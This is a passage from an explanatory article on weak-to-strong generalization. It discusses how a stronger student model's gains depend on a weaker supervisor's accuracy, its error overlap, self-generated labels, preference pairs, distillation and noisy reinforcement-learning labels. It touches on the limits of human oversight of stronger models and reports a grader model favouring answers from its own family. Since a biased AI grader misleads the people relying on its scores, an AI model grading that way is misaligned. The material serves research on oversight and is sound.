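On competition mathematics, the supervisor's accuracy hardly affected the student's gain. Qwen3-8B scored 18.9 percent before reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that matched the supervisor's labels. With supervisors that scored 4.3, 10.9 and 18.9 percent on the same test, it finished at 26.0, 27.2 and 26.8 percent, respectively. The last supervisor was the student's own starting version. The accuracy gap (supervisor minus student) ranged from −15 points to zero, while the gain stayed between 7 and 8.5 points.

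The chess results show that students with the same gap can gain very different amounts. Under the paper's test conditions, no student could solve any puzzles before training. The four larger Qwen3 students had equally accurate supervision and therefore the same gap, +6.9 points, but they finished at 22, 27, 34 and 38 percent, in order of size. The difference must have come from something that their starting accuracy did not measure.

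### Pretraining and the ability to use poor labels

What the student learned in pretraining is a likely explanation for how it can outperform a weaker supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which the correct answer depends on where an input lies along one direction in a high-dimensional space. The student has to find this direction, but the supervisor's estimate of it is partly wrong.

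A student that starts from a random direction is almost at right angles to the correct one. If the task is hard and the number of examples is only proportional to the number of dimensions, such a student learns next to nothing, even from gold labels. Pretraining can bring it close enough to learn. Within a certain region around the correct direction, Yao and colleagues prove that training on weak labels satisfies

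pull towards the correct direction ≥ μ × distance² − φ × distance

Distance here means how far the student is from the correct direction. The constant μ depends on the task, and φ is an upper limit on how much the supervisor's mistakes distort each training step. The right-hand side is positive whenever the distance is greater than φ/μ, so weak labels move the student closer to the correct direction until it is about φ/μ away, and then progress can stall. A student that starts closer than that has no such guarantee, and the same labels could move it further away.

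In this model, the student needs enough prior knowledge to learn from poor labels, but a student that is already very close to the truth may gain nothing from them. A negative gap alone doesn't show which case applies.

The proof guarantees this only in a small region, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, depending on which of the three kinds of network Yao and colleagues analyzed. In simulations, the region extended to about 50 degrees. They also tested hundreds of checkpoints of the open models Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in pretraining. Early checkpoints did not outperform their supervisors but later ones did, and the change was fairly abrupt.

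### Supervisors that make different mistakes

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can also differ in how many of a student's errors their labels can correct. Suppose a student is right on 80 percent of items and its supervisor on 70 percent, a gap of −10 points. If the student is already right on every item that the supervisor is, the supervisor's labels correct none of the student's errors. If their errors are unrelated, the supervisor is right on 70 percent of the items that the student gets wrong, which is 14 percent of all items.

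Goel and colleagues measure this with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same answer. Expected agreement is what that probability would be if the models had the same accuracies but their errors were unrelated. Similarity is therefore zero when the errors are unrelated and positive when the models tend to make the same mistakes.

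Goel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain across their pairs of models and tasks, so students gained more from supervisors that made different mistakes from their own. After they controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation shrank to −0.35. Similarity then explains only about 12 percent of the remaining variation in gain, so much of its apparent effect overlapped with that of the gap. Some of this overlap may come from how the measures are defined, because the gap and the gain are both calculated by subtracting the student's starting accuracy.

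Goel and colleagues also looked at items on which the supervisor and a student trained on gold labels gave different results. Where only the gold-trained student was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9 percent of the time, so it often relied on what it already knew instead of copying the supervisor's mistake. Where only the supervisor was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2 percent of the time. They attribute this to knowledge passed from the supervisor, but some of it could be chance, since a second student trained on gold labels would also get some of those items right.

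A student that answered correctly whenever either the gold-trained model or the supervisor did would score 89.2 percent, about 3 points above the usual ceiling. Better training methods might therefore let a student learn more from a supervisor than it would from gold labels alone.

Weak supervisors may become less able to correct stronger students as models improve. In early 2025, Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two difficult benchmarks and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. The comparison doesn't show why this happens. If the trend has continued, a supervisor nearly as capable as its student will correct fewer of the student's mistakes.

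Shared mistakes also distort grading. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark written answers without an answer key. It accepted 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent.

Experiments with small models as supervisors may make human oversight look more promising than it is, because a student model can copy its supervisor's errors more easily if it already represents them. Burns and colleagues point out that language models learn from human text, so future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including when that person is wrong. The student models in their experiments had never had to predict a smaller model's errors.

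### The trusted labels behind weak supervision

Many weak supervisors are useful only because they were first trained on human labels. For example, in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) used a public dataset of about 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies, in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful and harmless reply. They trained OPT-125M, a model with only 125 million weights, on some of these choices and used it to label the remaining pairs. They then trained larger models on its labels and, for comparison, on the crowdworkers' labels for the same pairs.

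Models trained on OPT-125M's labels scored slightly higher than those trained on human labels when a separate model rated their replies. For example, OPT-13B scored 6.91 with OPT-125M's labels and 6.69 with human labels, while Mistral-7B scored 7.90 and 7.19, respectively. When GPT-4 compared the replies instead, the two label sources performed about equally well.

Larger supervisors did not help much. OPT-1.3B scored 4.84 with labels from OPT-125M and 4.91 with labels from Llama-3-8B, both of which had the same training on human choices. It scored 4.52 with labels from GPT-4, which was only prompted. Training the supervisor on the task evidently mattered more than its general ability.

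When OPT-125M disagreed with the crowdworkers, it chose the better reply nearly half the time. This suggests that the human labels contained many errors, some of which the small model may have averaged out. But Tao and Li's scores measure the quality of the students' replies, not how well the students could judge replies before training, so it is unknown whether the annotator was more accurate than the pretrained student.

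Finding out where a weaker supervisor can help also requires gold labels. A hypothetical task has 1,000 items of two kinds.

| | Items | Supervisor | Student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | 200 | 90% | 60% | +30 |
| Kind 2 | 800 | 65% | 85% | −20 |
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 80% | −10 |

A student that copied all the supervisor's labels would fall from 80 to 70 percent. If it learned from the supervisor only on kind 1 and stayed the same on kind 2, it would rise to 86 percent. Someone who looked only at the overall gap would reject this supervisor, even though its labels on kind 1 could improve the student. But filling in the table requires gold labels for both kinds, and someone first has to work out what the kinds are.

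*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) automates the choice by having the student predict whether it can answer each question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 80 percent, the method uses the student's answer as the label. Otherwise it uses the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

| Task | GPT-2, the supervisor | Qwen-14B, ordinary training | Qwen-14B, selective training | Ceiling |
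|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| Everyday reasoning | 67.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 89.7% |

With Qwen-1.8B, a better supervisor, selective training added about 2.5 points on each task. Removing the step that predicts which questions the student can answer reduced that gain by between 0.7 and 2.5 points, so on some tasks most of the gain came from other parts of the method. The student needed gold-labelled questions from other datasets to learn to make these predictions.

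Uzunoğlu and colleagues judge the supervisor instead of the student. Their trust function is a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activity at the end of its answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. On the multiple-choice tests, 98 percent of the labels the function kept from Qwen3-0.6B were correct, although Qwen3-0.6B scored only 52.6 percent on the test questions. Students trained on the filtered labels gained almost as much as students trained on gold labels, and sometimes slightly more (see the earlier table).

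Filtering raises label accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily make the gap positive. On chess, the trust function tended to keep easier puzzles, which a good student may solve without help. Choosing puzzles of the same difficulty at random helped the two smaller students but not the two larger ones, so the easier puzzles explain only part of the benefit of filtering.

The trust function also needs gold labels, though not for the target task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained one on a large general-knowledge test and applied it to the five other multiple-choice tests. They trained another on school-competition mathematics and applied it to harder problems. Such transfer worked when the format stayed the same, but performance dropped when it changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. This is encouraging for an overseer who has trusted labels for an easier version of the task,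 but much less so for one who has them only for a different kind of task.

The search for a better training method can also use gold labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train Qwen3-4B on labels from a model with half a billion weights. The models' task was to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23 percent. The agents reached 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000.

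The agents never saw the gold labels, but they could submit predictions without limit and receive a PGR calculated from those labels. An overseer without gold labels could not search for methods this way, though a method found with them might work on other tasks. The agents' best method also worked for checking mathematics and code. Another worked for mathematics but not for code, because it relied on answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it added half a point, within the margin of error.

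### A task where experts struggle to agree

Trusted labels are especially hard to get for judging AI safety research proposals. Developers may want AI systems to do more of this research, and a person or a model would have to pick the promising ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability by asking a model which of two proposals experienced researchers preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored the proposals for each research question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. After revising their scores, they agreed 68 percent of the time on preferences they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs and an estimated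 agreement of 77 percent.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60 percent of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent 95 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were leading models on general tests of AI agents. By August 2026, general progress in AI had therefore not produced a reliable annotator for this task.

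If a student as good as the researchers trained on Fable 5's choices, the gap would be about −17 points. This rough figure depends on how reliable the labels are. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Counting only the pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals raises the measured agreement from 77 to 83 percent, but leaves just 50 of the 92 pairs.

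Fable 5 may still be better at some kinds of comparison than others. It was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

Ninety-two pairs are too few to establish which kinds of proposal the model could help with. If the model's errors and the researchers' are unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 45 percent of pairs, and the 95 percent interval for the accuracy gap would run from about −30 to −4 points. Reliably detecting a gap of 17 points would take about 113 pairs for each kind of proposal. Splitting the existing pairs evenly among four kinds would leave 23 of each, with a margin of error of about 27 points.

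## Results that a simple gap rule does not predict

A student can gain from a less accurate annotator if the annotator's errors are random, or if the student learned more in pretraining than its starting accuracy shows. Other exceptions to the gap rule have different causes. Some models have improved by training on labels they wrote themselves, or on pairs of answers that were both worse than their own. Others have lost ability by training on a better model's answers. Some of these results don't count against the claim that the gap matters, because the training data contained much more information than a category name.

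### A model that labels its own training data

When a model trains on its own answers, annotator and student are the same model, so the gap is zero and the sign version predicts no gain. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, nevertheless got large gains from self-generated labels. They did not use the model's first answers. Instead, they searched for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another, using the score

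score = w × Σ log P(labelᵢ | textᵢ, all the other labelled texts) − number of contradictions

The weight w balances the two parts of the score. Without the second part, the search could reach a high score by giving every text the same label. It is a contradiction, for example, to mark two different answers to the same maths problem as correct. The search has four steps and repeats the last three many times.

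1. Give random labels to eight texts.
2. Pick another text and give it the label that the model finds most probable with the other labelled texts in its prompt. The search can return to a text later, which lets it correct early mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts another one, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two texts and take the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

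Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B or 70B, on the labels. The table shows its accuracy after fine-tuning on these and other labels.

| Task | Own labels | GPT-4o's labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Is this claim true? | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (crowdworkers) |
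| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

Before training, the models were often no better than chance at the first three tasks, even with a carefully tuned prompt. After training, they did about as well as models trained on gold labels and better than models trained on GPT-4o's labels. People got about 60 percent right on the blog task.

This result contradicts the sign version only if the annotator's accuracy is measured on the model's first answers, which makes the gap zero despite the large gain. The labels found by the search must have been far more accurate than those answers, since they trained a student almost as well as gold labels did. The gap between the labels and the student was therefore positive, as the sign version requires. An engineer who applies the rule should score the labels rather than the model that wrote them.

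Another comparison by Wen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with any rule based on accuracy. They made a second set of labels with random errors, as accurate as the self-generated set, and gave the model each set as examples in its prompt. The self-generated labels led to substantially higher accuracy, although the gap was the same for both sets. In most of the experiments with planted errors, by contrast, random errors did less harm than an LLM's errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that self-generated labels work better because they match the model's existing understanding of the task. A prompt also holds far fewer examples than a training set (160 for the paired replies), so random errors have less chance to cancel out.

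*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. A large model can fit almost any set of labels, including a wrong one, so choosing between sets requires a criterion other than fit. The joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to the labels can serve as that criterion, because pretraining has already made some rules more natural than others.

The same preference limits the method. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in pretraining links the sun to good poetry, and the method did no better than guessing. A natural but wrong rule is a greater danger. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several such methods on a dataset with labels for both factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt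 specified factual correctness, the labels from all but one method matched political leaning more closely. The search cannot detect these systematic errors, because labels that follow political leaning can be just as easy to predict from one another as labels that follow factual correctness.

### Two weak answers and the difference between them

Ordinary fine-tuning makes an answer more probable. Chatbot developers often use preference training, which makes a chosen answer more probable relative to a rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a student model can learn from the difference between the two answers even if both are worse than what it would write itself.

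In their simplest experiment, which counted bold headings, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per answer before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Preference training that favoured answers with three headings over answers with two raised it to 81.1. The model turned nearly every word into a heading, because the pairs favoured more headings without setting a limit. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings hardly changed it from 5.9.

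In a realistic test, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a chat model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. For each pair of answers from two small models, they chose the larger model's answer without checking which was better. The gap in the table is the score of the larger of these two models minus Tülu's score.

| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Larger model's score | Gap | Final score | Gain |
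|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | −11.4 | 59.3 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | −1.7 | 61.1 | +3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | +0.3 | 63.4 | +6.2 |

The student gained 2.1 points from a model that scored 11 points lower. The best pair did as well as the original Tülu 3 data, which brought the student's score to 63.0. That data used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments.

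These results refute the sign version for preference training, but the same study supports it for ordinary fine-tuning. When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned the student on single answers from Qwen models of different sizes, the student improved only if the Qwen model had a higher benchmark score than it did. The sign version seems to hold only when the student imitates its labels. A preference pair instead involves the gap between its two answers, which doesn't depend on the student's accuracy.

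Geng and colleagues also prove that the effect can occur with yes-or-no labels. In their model, each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and α is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the correct one. A perfect classifier has α = 1 and a guessing one has α = 0. Training on the labels of a better and a worse annotator moves the student along the difference between their directions. A small step changes the student's own α in proportion to

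(α_better − α_worse) × (1 − α_student²) − α_student × overlap

The overlap is positive if the better annotator shares more of the student's errors than the worse one does. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so the overlap is usually close to zero. Suppose α is 0.3 for the better annotator, 0.1 for the worse one and 0.9 for the student, which correspond to accuracies of about 60, 53 and 86 percent. The first term is then 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.038, so the student improves although both annotators are far less accurate than it is. Training has to stop before the student picks up too many of the annotators' errors.

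A help desk could in principle use this with two LLM annotators if it knew which was better. If both give a ticket the same category, the two terms in the training loss cancel, so the student would learn only from tickets where the annotators disagree.

A larger difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers doesn't always improve the student more. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student's final score rose with the difference in ratings up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Two pairings made the student worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected answers came from one of the next two sizes down. The chosen and rejected answers were probably all much better than the student's own, so training may have taught it to avoid good answers.

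Later work has had less success with a single pair of models. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on answers from several such pairs, and its average score fell by 0.14 points. On the same prompts, answers from many models, ranked by an LLM, raised the score by 4.8 points. Geng and colleagues had raised a larger OLMo 2 model's score by 5 points with one pair, so the result depends on the models involved.

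Curci and colleagues attribute the failures to style. If every chosen answer comes from one model and every rejected answer from another, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts which answer is the chosen one. Let p_c and p_r be the shares of chosen and rejected answers that show the habit. Someone who looked only at the habit could pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

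If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 percent, choosing the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the larger model's answer 75 percent of the time. More data doesn't help, because every pair of answers contains the same clue. For two of the model pairs, a simple classifier using only formatting, such as bold type, separated chosen from rejected answers to maths problems with an AUC of 0.83 and 1.00. Drawing answers from nine models weakens the clue, and it improved the average result for three of the four student models that Curci and colleagues tested, but by much less than the LLM-ranked data did.

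Style may also explain an odd result in *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of solutions to maths problems, all written by the smaller Nemotron-4B. The student's score on maths tests rose from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0, whether the chosen and rejected solutions were right or wrong. It rose a little even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was correct. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, though the gains are small enough that generic effects of preference training could account for some of them. Either way, the share of correct final answers is a poor measure of what the student learns from these pairs.

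Developers nevertheless train large models on paired answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a round of preference training after ordinary fine-tuning. This round raised the 32-billion-weight reasoning model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7 but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 83.9 to 80.6.

### Losing mathematical ability to a better model's answers

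In experiments published in May 2026, some chat models got worse at mathematics after training on a stronger model's answers. Researchers fine-tuned the chat models on other models' answers to everyday requests, then gave them 200 problems from each of four tests. The chat models mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on multiple-choice exam questions, but some did much worse on two sets of mathematics problems. Qwen models lost mathematical ability even when the answers came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both stronger than the Qwen models.

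The researchers fitted a line to predict each student's loss from the performance gap between annotator and student. The line predicted a substantial loss when the two were equally good, and no loss only when the annotator was about 13 points better. The gap therefore had some predictive value, but a rule based only on its sign puts the turning point at zero.

The slope of the line depends heavily on the Llama models, which were poor at mathematics and whose answers harmed other students the most. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.389, so the gap explained about 15 percent of the variation in loss. Some of that could arise because the gap and the loss are both calculated from the student's starting score.

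The researchers think the students picked up a way of reasoning that they weren't good at. Qwen models normally lay out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped doing this after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which rarely writes this way. Several further tests support this explanation.

- A little extra training on everyday answers that the student had written before the experiment usually restored most of its mathematical ability, though these answers had nothing to do with the tests.
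- Starting the student's solution with a few words from its original self also helped. The same words helped Llama models much less.
- Training on lists of numbers from the other model did much less damage than training on its prose, although the students found the numbers harder to predict.
- Some Qwen models can reason at length before answering or skip this step. Training them with the step switched off, then switching it on for the test, reduced the loss.

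The quick recovery suggests that the students still had the ability but could no longer use it well. Other remedies worked less consistently. Reinforcement learning restored some students but not others. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of a small added set, training on its own earlier answers didn't fully restore a 70-billion-weight Llama model.

These results are consistent with the gap rule for ticket sorting. The training data contained no labels for the mathematics tests, so the difference in mathematical skill wasn't a gap between labels and student on the task being trained. But the results suggest limiting the rule to short categorical labels. A student can copy the reasoning style of an annotator that writes out full explanations, but not of one that returns only "Hardware". If a company wants its student to explain decisions, comparing the two models' accuracy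 may not reveal the risk.

### Annotators that are too strong

An annotator can also supply more information than a student can absorb. This happens in a form of distillation used during pretraining, where the annotator is called the teacher. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and the student learns to match these probabilities.

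Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. They measured each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts real text. Their formula has the form

student's loss = teacher's loss + cost of imperfect imitation

A better teacher has a lower loss, but its probabilities are harder to match, so imperfect imitation can add more to the student's loss. Suppose three teachers have losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2, and imperfect imitation adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45. The students then have losses of 2.7, 2.6 and 2.65, so the middle teacher is the best choice. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap.

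Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss. The point at which a better teacher becomes harder to learn from depends on the ratio between that loss and the loss the student would reach on real text alone. The difference between annotator and student therefore matters, but making it larger eventually hurts. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the best teacher also changes with the student's training budget.

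*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) tested 24 teachers on a student with 1.7 billion weights. The student learned from a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the real next words. Without a teacher, it averaged 40.1 percent on 15 benchmarks. The table shows the four teachers with the most training. The last column gives the average relative change across benchmarks, so a gain of 4.3 percent is less than 2 percentage points.

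| Teacher's weights | Teacher's accuracy | Difference from student without a teacher | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 40.1% | 0 | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 43.2% | +3.1 | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 45.4% | +5.3 | 3.5% |
| 8 billion | 46.6% | +6.5 | 2.8% |

The teacher with the best score gave a smaller gain than two weaker ones. Because there was only one student, the best-scoring teacher also had the largest gap, so this result counts against label accuracy as much as against the gap. A teacher that averaged only 37.8 percent still gave a gain of 1.3 percent. The real text probably kept the student from learning many of that teacher's mistakes, and the student did best when the weak teacher had little weight in the mixture.

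Chance may explain part of the ranking. Lu and Liu trained some models twice at the same size and on the same amount of text, and one such pair differed by 0.7 points, or about 1.7 percent. The difference between the gains from the 1.7-billion and 8-billion teachers is smaller, at 1.5 percent. Lu and Liu also tried six mixtures for each teacher and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate small gains. However, the 8-billion teacher's results on text from other sources also peaked and then declined as the teacher got more training. This decline and Busbridge and colleagues' larger set of experiments make it likely that the effect is real.

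This result contradicts the gain version of the gap rule for training that matches an LLM's probabilities, but probably not for training on category labels. A small student can lack the capacity to match thousands of probabilities at every position. An LLM that sorts tickets gives the student only one of eight category names per ticket. If it made no mistakes, its labels would be the same as gold labels, so a help desk has little reason to avoid an annotator for being too accurate.

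### Wrong labels that have no effect

In reinforcement learning, some wrong labels don't influence the student at all. The student writes several solutions to a problem, and each one earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes a solution more or less probable according to its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

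If none of the student's solutions match the label, every reward and advantage is 0, and the student learns nothing from that problem. So a wrong label does harm only if the student sometimes produces the same wrong answer.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared inactive and active label errors. They trained a student model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 800 mathematics problems and replaced between 10 and 90 percent of the correct labels. The replacements were either strings the student was unlikely ever to write (inactive errors) or wrong answers taken from the student's own solutions during training (active errors). Before training, the student averaged 24.8 percent on six mathematics tests.

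| Wrong labels | Final score, inactive errors | Final score, active errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With label accuracy at 10 percent, the gap was about −15 points for both active and inactive errors. The student gained 11.4 points with inactive errors and lost 3.1 with active ones. The gap is approximate because the training problems may have been easier or harder than the test problems, but that can't explain why the two results differ. Every wrong label lowers label accuracy, even if it never affects a reward. With inactive errors, the student was in effect learning from 80 correctly labelled problems and ignoring the other 720.

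Much of the improvement may not have come from the labels. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that ignores the labels and rewards whichever answer the student gives most often. A student trained this way reached 36.9 percent, slightly more than the student trained with half the labels wrong. Some of the gain may come from learning the form of an answer, as with the students of much weaker supervisors.

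The student's own answers can also repair the labels. Yang and colleagues replaced a label with the student's most common answer if that answer was becoming more frequent and had stayed the same over earlier rounds. With half the labels wrong, this raised the final score from 36.1 to 44.9 percent for inactive errors and from 35.5 to 41.9 percent for active errors. With 90 percent of the labels wrong and active errors, it helped much less, and the student finished at 25.1 percent, about where it had started.

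Real annotators probably make many errors that affect training, since language models often make the same mistakes. An engineer can estimate how many labels will affect training by having the student solve each problem several times beforehand and counting the problems on which at least one answer matches the label. This needs no gold labels, but it can't show which of the matching labels are wrong.
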